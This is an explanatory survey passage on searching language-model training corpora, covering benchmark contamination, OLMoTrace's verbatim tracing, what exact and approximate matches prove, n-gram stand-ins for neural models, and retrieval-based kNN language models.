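Xu and colleagues used their index to search the training corpus for questions from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. If the corpus contains a test question, which is called contamination, a model may have memorised the answer, and its score will then overstate its ability.

They took up to 1,000 entries from each of 24 benchmarks. For each entry they extracted every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word, and calculated what share of these strings occurs at least once in a corpus. They called an entry "dirty" if the share was 80% or more, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "clean" below that. These are the percentages of dirty entries for six of the benchmarks:

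| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
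| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for MMLU and ARC are the most worrying, because developers have reported these scores for years. The SQuAD figure is less serious than it looks. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the questions about it, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so we would expect to find them on the web.

Contamination can also change abruptly from one crawl to the next. In the May 2025 crawl, 74.2% of the GSM8K entries were dirty. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, a doctoral dissertation (Liu, 2025), has a fuller table that gives 0.7% for April and 7.3% for June. MGSM, a benchmark made by translating GSM8K questions, also jumped in May, to 72.8%. Most likely, the May crawl picked up a page or two with a copy of the test set. A developer who trained on the unfiltered May crawl instead of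 April's would therefore have most of the test in the corpus.

Because the index gives locations as well as counts, Xu and colleagues could check their matches by retrieving the documents and having a language model sort them. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty entries appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. About 1% were false alarms, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line in unrelated dialogue. The search also misses questions that have been reworded or even capitalised differently, so the true contamination rates are probably higher.

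These rates are for corpora, and a developer may remove test questions from a corpus before training. But the rates give outsiders a reason to ask whether the developer did so. Xu and colleagues publish results for new crawls in a public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, where anyone can submit another benchmark for checking.

### Tracing a whole answer

To look up a phrase, an auditor first has to choose one. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice. It takes a chatbot's answer, finds the parts that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute that publishes its models' training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

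The system first finds every maximal matching span, which is a stretch of the answer that occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer stretch that also does. Spans cannot start or end mid-word or run past the end of a sentence or line. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, contains about 105,000 possible spans, far too many to look up one by one.

OLMoTrace needs only one search for each starting position. It searches for all the text from that position to the end of the answer, which will almost never be in the corpus. The binary search then ends where that text would fall in the suffix array, and the suffix with the longest matching beginning must be just before or just after that place. For example, "abb" does not occur in "aabaca", but it would fall between the suffixes "abaca" and "aca". It shares two letters with "abaca" and one with "aca", so the longest match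 is "ab". The system then goes through the matches from left to right and drops any that ends no later than an earlier one, because the earlier match already covers it.

Each binary search takes about 40 steps, and each step reads the disk twice in each of 12 shards, which makes 960 reads per token. The disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so 100 tokens take about 1.2 seconds.

Many of the spans are uninteresting stock phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the least probable ones. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long spans and spans with rare words have low products. In the corpus of four short documents, the product for "the cat" is 4/12 × 3/12 = 1/12. For "dog sat" it is 1/12 × 3/12 = 1/48, the same as for the longer "the cat sat", because "dog" is rare. Liu and colleagues first tried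 keeping the longest spans, but those spans led to less relevant documents. The remaining spans average 10.4 tokens, according to Liu's dissertation.

For each remaining span, the system retrieves up to 10 passages from the training data, choosing 10 at random if there are more. It then joins overlapping spans into a single highlight and combines passages from the same document.

Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document matches a query. The score is a sum over the words of the query:

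BM25 = sum of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and length is the document's length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words found in fewer documents. The constants k and b are typically about 1.5 and 0.75. With k = 1.5 and a document of average length, a word adds its IDF to the score if it occurs once, 1.43 times its IDF if it occurs twice, and never more than 2.5 times its IDF. The formula therefore favours documents that contain many of the query's rarer words over documents that repeat one of them.

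OLMoTrace uses the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query, and calculates the IDF from the retrieved documents only. Longer answers produce higher scores, so the system divides each score by a number proportional to the answer's length before labelling the document's relevance as high, medium or low. About 14% of documents get the top label. The ranking is based on shared vocabulary, so a top-ranked document is probably on the same subject as the answer, but it did not necessarily influence the model more than the others.

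### How well the tracing works

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 98 conversations between Ai2 staff and OLMo models. Finding the spans and retrieving the passages took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, which is fast enough for someone to use while reading the answer. The machine had 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no graphics processor.

Liu and colleagues also measured the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. A document scores 0 if it is on a different topic, 1 if its topic is broader, 2 if the topic is right but the context is slightly different or the document is too specific, and 3 if it is a direct match. A human expert scored the documents from an early version of the system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored the same documents, and its scores agreed fairly well with the expert's (rank correlation 0.73). After that, they used only GPT-4o's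 scores while they improved the settings.

| Version | Judge | First document | Top five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

The changes improved GPT-4o's scores, mainly for the documents below the first. But GPT-4o also guided the tuning, apparently on the same conversations, so the final scores may be slightly too high, and no human scored the final version. Even if the scores are accurate, they are moderate. Only 63% of the documents ranked first scored 2 or 3, and the rest were about something else or something broader. This is to be expected, because the system selects documents by shared wording, and a ten-token phrase can appear in a document on almost any subject.

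One of the examples in the paper is a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMo solved it correctly, and one line of its working calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten:

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

OLMoTrace found this exact line in the model's post-training data, the smaller set of examples that developers use after the main training to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The model may therefore have learned the line as a piece of text, although the match doesn't prove this. Someone who saw only the answer would assume that the model had done the sum.

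Post-training data makes up about 0.03% of the tokens in the corpus, but Liu found that it supplied 2.4% of the documents retrieved for the 98 conversations. The post-training examples are written in the style of a chatbot's answers, which probably explains much of the difference. Nearly all the other documents came from pre-training, the main stage of training, in which the model learns from web pages, code and other general text.

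### Which models people can trace

Ai2 launched OLMoTrace in April 2025 for three models, which HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists as OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. In November 2025 Ai2 extended it to the new Olmo 3 family, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think. Users can run OLMoTrace by pressing a button below an answer in the Ai2 Playground, a public website where Ai2 lets people try its models. Ai2 still linked to the Playground at the end of November 2026, and Olmo 3 appears to be the newest family OLMoTrace covers.

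Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement advertises "full traceability back to training data". Ai2 adds, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". This goes further than the OLMoTrace paper, which warns readers not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. The tool only shows where the training data contains passages that the model reproduced word for word.

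No developer of a closed model appears to offer anything similar. The nearest feature that Liu and colleagues describe is the "double-check response" button in Google's Gemini app, which highlights parts of an answer and shows similar text from Google Search. That may help a user check a fact, but it finds current web pages, which may never have been in Gemini's training data. Any company could run OLMoTrace's open-source core on its own corpus, but doing so would reveal what it had trained on, including any copyrighted or personal text.

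## What a verbatim match proves and what it misses

When OLMoTrace highlights part of an answer and shows a training document with the same words, the match proves that the words were in the training corpus. It does not prove that the model copied them, that this document caused the model to write them, or that what they say is true, though a reader may draw those conclusions too.

Many phrases are so common that a model may produce them without copying, just as two writers may use them independently. Even if the model did copy the words, it may have learned them from a document the tool doesn't show, since it displays at most ten passages for a span that could occur thousands of times. False sentences also match as easily as true ones. Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace for fact-checking, but any support for a fact comes from reading the matched document, not from the match itself.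 In their example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. They expect the user to open the document and check its context and web address, because words can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable.

The OLMoTrace paper therefore warns against treating retrieved documents as causes, citations or supporting evidence for an answer. It also justifies its method with the heuristic that documents sharing an answer's wording are likely to have influenced that answer. These statements don't conflict, because the heuristic could hold on average and still fail for any particular document. Testing the heuristic requires changing the training data or estimating the effect of a change.

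A missing highlight proves even less, because OLMoTrace hides all but the least probable matches.

### How often words match by chance

Suppose that the tokens in a corpus are independent of each other, and that each token in a span has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In a corpus of N tokens, a given span of n tokens should then occur about this many times:

expected occurrences = N × (1/10,000)^n

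In the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches, a given three-token sequence would be expected to occur by chance 4.6 times, and a given five-token sequence 0.00000005 times. By this estimate, a three-token match is no evidence of copying, while a five-token match is almost proof of it.

Real text repeats itself far more than this, because each word makes some next words much more likely than others. After "at the end of the", the word "day" is likely. If the first token of a stock phrase has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each later token has a probability of 1/4 given the ones before it, a five-token phrase should occur about 1.8 million times in the same corpus, and a ten-token phrase about 1,750 times.

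Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, derived a limit that allows for this. They assumed that for nine tokens out of ten, no continuation has a probability above about 0.29. The chance that a new passage of n tokens is already in the corpus is then at most

N × 0.29^(0.9n)

For the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens, they concluded that almost all passages of 23 tokens or more should be new. But the last line of their algebra contains an error, and this formula puts the chance of a match below 1% only for passages of 28 tokens or more. For passages of ten tokens it gives a number far above 1, so it doesn't limit the chance. The assumption also fails for licences, forms and templates, where nearly every token is predictable. Searching for text that people wrote independently is the practical way to find out how much text matches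 without copying.

### Comparing models with human writers

McCoy and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2021, with a set of tests called RAVEN. According to Merrill and colleagues' summary, small models repeated short sequences from their training data more often than held-out human text did, and long sequences less often. The largest training corpus was 40 gigabytes, about 3% the size of the Pile.

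Held-out text is a poor baseline if the corpus is full of duplicates. Merrill and colleagues found that 25% of the Pile's held-out documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training text. They therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete, and compared them with text from Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile. The table gives the percentage of sequences that occur in the Pile:

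| Length of sequence | New human text | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 95 | 92 |
| 10 tokens | 2 | 7 |
| 100 tokens | 0 | 1 |

One in 50 of the ten-token sequences in the human text matched, whereas practically none would have if tokens were independent. If the model would match at the same rate without copying, about two in seven of its ten-token matches are of the kind that people produce anyway, and copying probably explains the rest. But the comparison can't show which matches were copied. Some of the copied text was also of little interest, such as a 64-token piece of the Apache software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

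The rate of verbatim matches also depends on the model's settings. When Merrill and colleagues had Pythia always pick its most probable token, 31% of its ten-token sequences were in the Pile instead of 7%.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on commercial chatbots of the time. Because the developers keep their training data secret, the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text instead. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared in this web text, whereas the median human text on the same tasks had none. Plagiarism by some reviewers contaminated the human baseline, raising the average for human-written film reviews above 7%.

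They also asked the models for news articles about events from before and after the end of their training data. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Stock phrases of journalism can't explain that, since both sets of articles have them, so memorisation probably accounts for much of the difference. Some of it may also be because the web text ended in March 2022 and had no reports of later events for the articles to match.

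Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, turned the idea into a score, the Creativity Index. It is the share of a text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words found on the web, summed over a range of values of L. They first removed documents that copied or quoted famous books, so that the books would not match themselves. Extracts from published novels scored 52% higher on average than fiction by ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models of that period, and famous speeches scored 115% higher than the models' speeches.

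It is doubtful whether this is creativity. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions in stories by people and models. In about 91% of their judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers did not rate the expression as creative. One highly novel expression that didn't work in context was GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the expressions that writers found creative were less novel than average, so a highlighted phrase may be an original use of common words.

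### What exact search misses

Exact search misses translations as well as rewording. Searching a corpus for GSM8K's English questions, for example, would not find MGSM's translations of them. A change in capitalization can also hide a copy, because "This is a string" and "THIS Is A stRing" become different tokens.

The most serious gap is near-duplicates. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured its effect by removing text and retraining:

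1. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it wrote the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did this for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

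The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. Many of these passages came from templates. One began by asking where the Irish McSweeney family came from, then asked about the McSweeney crest and coat of arms. A model that has seen the same page for other surnames needs only to copy the name from the prompt. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen passages, and in every case found one that had escaped the filter. They found no sign that the models had produced long passages word for word without a near-duplicate in their training data, although much larger models might be able to.

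This result also weakens the inference that a matching text in the corpus caused the model's output. An exact search of the original corpus would have found a source for every one of these passages, but deleting all the exact copies didn't stop the model from completing up to 40% of them.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, added altered copies of them to a model's training data, and tested how well the model's probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on. Then they worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. These are the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

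| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| A random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 15 of 100 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore contribute more to memorisation than one exact copy. Paraphrases, which keep the meaning, contribute less than copies made nonsensical by random tokens, and paraphrases contribute more when they share more four-token sequences with the original. So memorisation seems to depend mainly on shared tokens. The models were small and had already been trained before they saw the passages, so the results may understate the role of meaning. The test also measures only memorised wording, so it doesn't rule out a model learning a fact from a paraphrase without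 memorising the sentence.

Near-duplicates are common in real corpora. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow one template with a few details changed. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus from which its builders had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50.

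Text that shares only a name with an email address can also help a model reproduce that address. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained models on text with email addresses that each occurred once. Some addresses could not be extracted soon after a model trained on them, but could be after it trained on other text. For 177 such addresses, the researchers removed the later text that contained the same names and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted. Part of this may be chance, because in a smaller test on four addresses, replacing the later text with a fresh selection left them extractable in only 36% of trials. Still, a search for one of these addresses would find the document that contains it and miss the text that helped the model reproduce it.

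### When a text counts as training data

Developers usually count a text as "in the training data" if it shares n-grams with that data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for contamination, and Meta looked for shared sequences of eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues' own definition counts a text as a member of the corpus if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there.

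No value of n works well. With n = 50, the definition excludes passages that a model can recite because it learned them from near-duplicates. With n = 5, the researchers deleted every 50-token window that shared a five-token sequence with a memorised passage. The retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed 31% of the corpus, whereas deleting exact copies removed 0.05%.

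A small n also counts documents as members of the training corpus when they were never in it. In Merrill and colleagues' baseline, 2% of the ten-token sequences in new human writing were already in the Pile, which is about 20 per 1,000-token document on average. With n = 10, many documents written after the corpus was complete would therefore count as members. One of them shared 66 consecutive tokens with the Pile, so it would count even with n = 50.

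A dishonest developer could exploit the definition by training on scrambled copies of a benchmark and truthfully reporting no n-gram overlap. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen and created up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. In one test, each token had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. After a little further training on these versions, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters completed the original text word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters generally worked too, and larger models succeeded more often.

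The researchers conclude that a better similarity measure would not be enough, because the scrambled versions carry information about the original that only someone with access to the original could have put there. On this view, an auditor needs to know both what the training data contains and how the developer made it.

### Searching for approximate matches

Some newer tools look for similar wording. *SoftMatcha* (2025) represents words as vectors and accepts words with similar vectors, so it can match a synonym. Its successor, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), searches 1.4 trillion tokens. In a test with 400 English queries written by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, it found nothing for 2.3% of them, compared with 5.8% for exact search, a difference of 14 queries. The 2.3% doesn't measure how often its matches are wrong, and a looser threshold would lower it by accepting worse matches.

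Lu and colleagues provide better evidence that approximate matches carry information, because they compared models with people. When they counted close paraphrases as well as exact matches, the gap between human and model fiction grew from 52% to 102.5%. If the extra matches had been coincidences, they should have lowered both scores about equally. But to limit computation, Lu and colleagues looked for paraphrases only in the documents that BM25 ranked as most similar to the text, so they would have missed paraphrases in documents that share few of its words.

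Counting edits is better suited to finding the near-duplicates that drive memorisation, but it takes a lot of computation. Shilov and colleagues scanned only 5% of SlimPajama for their 100 sequences and extrapolated. An auditor who uses any of these methods also has to choose a similarity threshold. Before treating an exact match as evidence of copying, the auditor has to compare it with a human baseline. For an approximate match, that baseline has to be calculated at the same threshold.

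## How well n-gram counts predict what neural models write

Searching the corpus can find a model's words but not explain why the model produced them. One way to look for an explanation is to build a count-based model from the same corpus and use it as a readable stand-in for the neural one. Wherever the two models made the same prediction, an auditor would have a list of passages from which to calculate it. This helps only if the models agree most of the time and their agreement is evidence of how the neural model works.

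### The ∞-gram model

The largest count-based model that researchers have compared with neural ones is the ∞-gram model of Liu and colleagues. It predicts from the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

P(w | prompt) = count(longest matching ending, w) / count(longest matching ending)

To find that ending, the model starts with the whole prompt and drops tokens from the start, one at a time, until the rest occurs at least once. In the four documents used earlier ("the cat sat" twice, "the cat ran" and "the dog sat"), the prompt "a dog" does not occur, so the model drops "a". "Dog" occurs once, before "sat", so "sat" gets a probability of 1 and "ran" gets 0.

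Katz's backoff would shorten the context again for "ran", because the count of "dog ran" is zero. The ∞-gram model backs off only when the count of the context itself is zero. It therefore uses the same context for every possible next token, and the probabilities add up to 1 without the discount that Katz's method needs. But it gives a great many tokens a probability of zero, so Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy instead of its perplexity.

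The researchers measured the 47% accuracy on human text using 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Half of the model's matches were at least six tokens long. For more than half of all tokens, the matching context had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was right in 75% of these cases.

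The ∞-gram model often predicts correctly where a neural model fails, which makes it a less faithful stand-in for that model. On the tokens that Meta's Llama 2 models predicted worst, the ∞-gram model was still right more than 20% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also had neural models continue the first 50 tokens of each document, using three methods to choose tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws tokens at random after adjusting how even their probabilities are. Nucleus sampling draws at random only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. More randomness led to shorter matches and less agreement with the ∞-gram model. Greedy text had longer matches than human writing, and nucleus sampling came closest to human writing.

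Overall, the ∞-gram model agreed with the neural models' text about as often as with human text. People did not write the human text by counting n-grams in the Pile, so a similar score for a neural model is no evidence that it counts them. In greedy text from the smallest Llama 2 model, agreement dropped sharply at match lengths of 19, 23, 27 and 31 tokens, a pattern that counting would not produce. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the network encodes token positions.

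### Choosing a different rule for each prediction

The ∞-gram model always uses an unbroken run of tokens at the end of the prompt. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) allows more flexible rules. Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. This gives several hundred rules, each with its own prediction.

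The wildcards let counts generalise a little. After "the dog", the rule that keeps both tokens gives "sat" a probability of 1. The rule that keeps "the" and replaces "dog" with a wildcard counts what follows "the" plus any one token, which is "sat" three times and "ran" once. It therefore gives "ran" a probability of 1/4, based on a sentence about a cat.

Nguyen trained neural models on two datasets: TinyStories, 480 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each token of held-out text, a program then picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the neural model's. The table gives the percentage of cases where the chosen rule and the neural model had the same top token.

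| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest match, up to seven tokens | 57 | 44 |
| Best rule that keeps only the last few tokens | 65 | 53 |
| Best rule that keeps or drops any token | 71 | 59 |
| Best of all the rules, including wildcards | 79 | 68 |

The fixed rule is in effect the ∞-gram model limited to seven tokens of context. It is the only one of the four that an auditor could use in place of the neural model, because the others choose a rule after looking at the neural model's prediction. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some will match the neural model's top token by luck.

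Nguyen checked for this by comparing the full probability distributions as well as the top tokens. Matching the neural model's prediction would require moving 47% of the fixed rule's probability to other tokens on TinyStories and 60% on Wikipedia. For the best of all the rules, it would require moving 27% and 39%. The extra rules therefore improve the fit, but even the best one's predictions still differ noticeably from the neural model's.

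Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit a given context. Agreement between models is a partial guide to whether any rule will fit. Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders and found that where their predictions were similar, some rule usually fitted well, even in rare contexts. Nguyen also doubts that rules about literal tokens could account for a current model writing a rhyming poem about mathematics, and suggests that rules about categories of words might do better.

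### Why agreement does not show that a model counts

Two methods can be equally accurate and still work differently. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a count-based method with OLMo 7B, a neural model, on 719 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams, each asking for the most likely of five diagnoses. The count-based method looks up how often each symptom in the question appears near the name of each diagnosis in OLMo's training corpus, then picks the diagnosis with the best combined score, allowing for how common each name is. It got 46.7% right, and OLMo got 44.1%.

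OLMo had a similar score but didn't seem to be doing much the same thing, since the two methods gave the same answer to only 38.3% of the questions. Unrelated methods with these scores would agree on about 28% if their wrong answers were spread evenly. OLMo and the other method were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected by chance.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the neural model makes its predictions, since different calculations can give the same result on every case tested. A better test changes something, such as the training text, and checks whether the prediction changes as the theory requires. Suppose someone adds a second copy of "the cat ran" to the four documents. The ∞-gram prediction after "the dog" stays the same, because it depends only on "the dog sat". Under the wildcard rule, the probability of "ran" rises from 1/4 to 2/5. Retraining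 a neural model on the new corpus several times, to average out the randomness, would show which rule it followed, if either.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind. The researchers counted how often each country's name had appeared in a model's training data by each stage of training. They also varied how often names appeared in synthetic and natural training data to see which rules of thumb a model learns for comparing things, and in what order.

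Researchers can also change the network. They identify a circuit, a group of components that seems to perform a calculation, then alter or disable it and see whether the output changes as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treats this causal check as a separate step from finding the circuit.

### Counting within the prompt

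Neural models can learn to do something very like n-gram counting on the text of the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention heads. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight and combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. An induction head is a circuit spanning two layers that looks for an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies the token that followed it.

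Earlier analyses treated this as counting exact matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that the circuit can also count partial matches. Heads in the first layer copy the last few tokens to each position, so that every position carries a record of its own context. A head in the second layer compares the current context with the context of each earlier token, and gives that token a weight:

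weight = e^(β × number of context tokens that match)

P(w) = (total weight of earlier tokens that are w + c/V) / (total weight of all earlier tokens + c)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and β and c are constants that the network learns. (In the full version, β can differ for each place in the context.)

Suppose the circuit uses two tokens of context, each match multiplies the weight by 10, c is 0 and the prompt is "red cat sat big cat ran red cat". The current context is "red cat". "Sat" came after "red cat", which matches in both places, so it gets a weight of 100. "Ran" came after "big cat", which matches in one place, so it gets 10. The other four tokens with a full context have no matches and get 1 each. The probability of "sat" is therefore 100/114, or 0.88, and that of "ran" is 0.09. Exact counting would give "sat" a probability of 1 and "ran" 0. As β grows, the circuit approaches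 exact counting. A smaller β gives more weight to partial matches, much as interpolation mixes in shorter contexts.

The constant c comes from a marker that many models place at the start of the text. The head can give weight to this marker whatever the rest of the prompt contains, which is equivalent to adding the same small count, called a pseudo-count, to every token in the vocabulary. If c is 10 and the vocabulary is just the five words in the prompt, each word gains 2 and the probability of "sat" falls to 102/124, or 0.82. Pseudo-counts help prevent overconfident predictions when there is little data.

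D'Angelo and colleagues then trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depended on the few before it. The trained networks had the attention patterns that the theory predicts, and they matched or beat classical count-based methods in the settings where smoothing should help. Unlike a match between outputs, the attention patterns are evidence about how the networks calculate their predictions. But the sequences were artificial, so we can't infer from these results how much of a chatbot's answer comes from such circuits.

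The training corpus shaped the circuit, but the circuit counts only positions in the prompt. If a user pastes in an unpublished letter and the model repeats a phrase from it, a search of the training corpus may find nothing, so an auditor has to search the prompt as well.

### Whether a low count warns of a false answer

Counts might help an auditor decide which answers to distrust, even when they cannot reproduce a model's predictions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often models answered correctly. They found this for several corpora and for models of up to 176 billion parameters, and report that the relationship is causal.

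*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. After pre-training, a model's rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) should be at least the share of training facts that appear only once. If a tenth of the facts of some kind appeared once, the model should get at least a tenth of them wrong. This minimum doesn't apply to a model that declines to answer, and it describes a whole class of facts, so it can't be used to identify which answers are false.

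Counts of the exact word sequences in questions and answers only weakly predict whether a model's answer is false. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using counts from their training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. When one correct and one false answer to general-knowledge questions were picked at random, the correct answer's question had the higher n-gram score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor.

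Using both helped a little. On the TriviaQA benchmark, a simple classifier's accuracy at spotting false answers rose from 77.3% to 78.1%. On NQ-Open it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but the results varied widely between runs, and part of the gain came from catching outputs where the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer. Exact word sequences also recur too rarely to measure what a model knows. Of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open's questions, 44% never occur in the corpus, including parts of ordinary sentences.

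Counting how often names occur together works better. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each sentence as OLMo 2 writes it. If a sentence links two names that never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training corpus, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one case, the model wrote that a Polish film director's mother was Anna Żuławski. Her name and the director's never appeared together in the corpus, and the search produced the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

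The system also looks up questions whose names are rare in the corpus. On a test that requires combining several facts, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 20.1% without lookup to 32.7%, while the best rival method reached 25.3%. These gains depend on both the lookups and the warnings, so Min and colleagues also examined the warnings alone. In a sample of questions the system answered wrongly, the check on pairs of names flagged about half of the false sentences. In 59% to 68% of the false sentences it missed, the two names did occur together, but in a different relation from the one the model stated. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it can't show how often the check flags a true sentence.

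A high count doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined programming answers in which models recommended software packages that don't exist. For one model, about 72% of the invented names occurred in the training corpus, for example as the name of a file in someone's project or of a function in another package. The study also found that when Llama models named the wrong university for a person, the right one was often in the corpus.

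A count of zero needs checking before an auditor treats it as a warning. The search matches exact text, so it may find no cases of a name near "NYC" even if the name often appears near "New York City". *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that the public index for OLMo 2 leaves out the text from a short final stage of pre-training. A failed search also looks like a count of zero, because the search service returns nothing when it is down or receives a badly formed query. An auditor can rule out a failed search by looking up a phrase known to be in the corpus.

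## Language models that predict from stored text

Searching a corpus or building a count-based stand-in from it doesn't change the neural model, which still computes every probability from its parameters alone. Another approach is to modify the model to use stored text each time it predicts. Part of each probability then comes from passages that an auditor can list, as in an n-gram model. How much this helps an auditor depends on how large that part is and on whether anyone can check why the model selected those passages.

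### How a kNN-LM predicts

Khandelwal and colleagues built the best-known model of this kind in 2019. Their kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model) takes a finished neural model and adds a datastore, a searchable store of contexts and the tokens that followed them. It needs no further training and works in four steps:

1. The network reads a body of text once, usually its own training corpus. At every position, a program saves the context vector that the network computes there, together with the token that comes next. For the document "the cat sat", one entry would be the vector for "the cat", paired with "sat".
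2. To predict a token, the network turns the prompt into a context vector, and the program finds the k stored vectors closest to it. The distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues used the nearest 1,024 entries.
3. Each of these neighbours gets a weight of e^(−distance), divided by the total so that the weights add up to 1. A token's probability is the total weight of the neighbours that it followed.
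4. The program mixes this probability with the network's own.

P(w) = λ × P_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) × P_neural(w)

The last step uses the interpolation formula from n-gram models, with a neural network's prediction replacing the one from the shorter context. As before, builders tune λ on held-out text.

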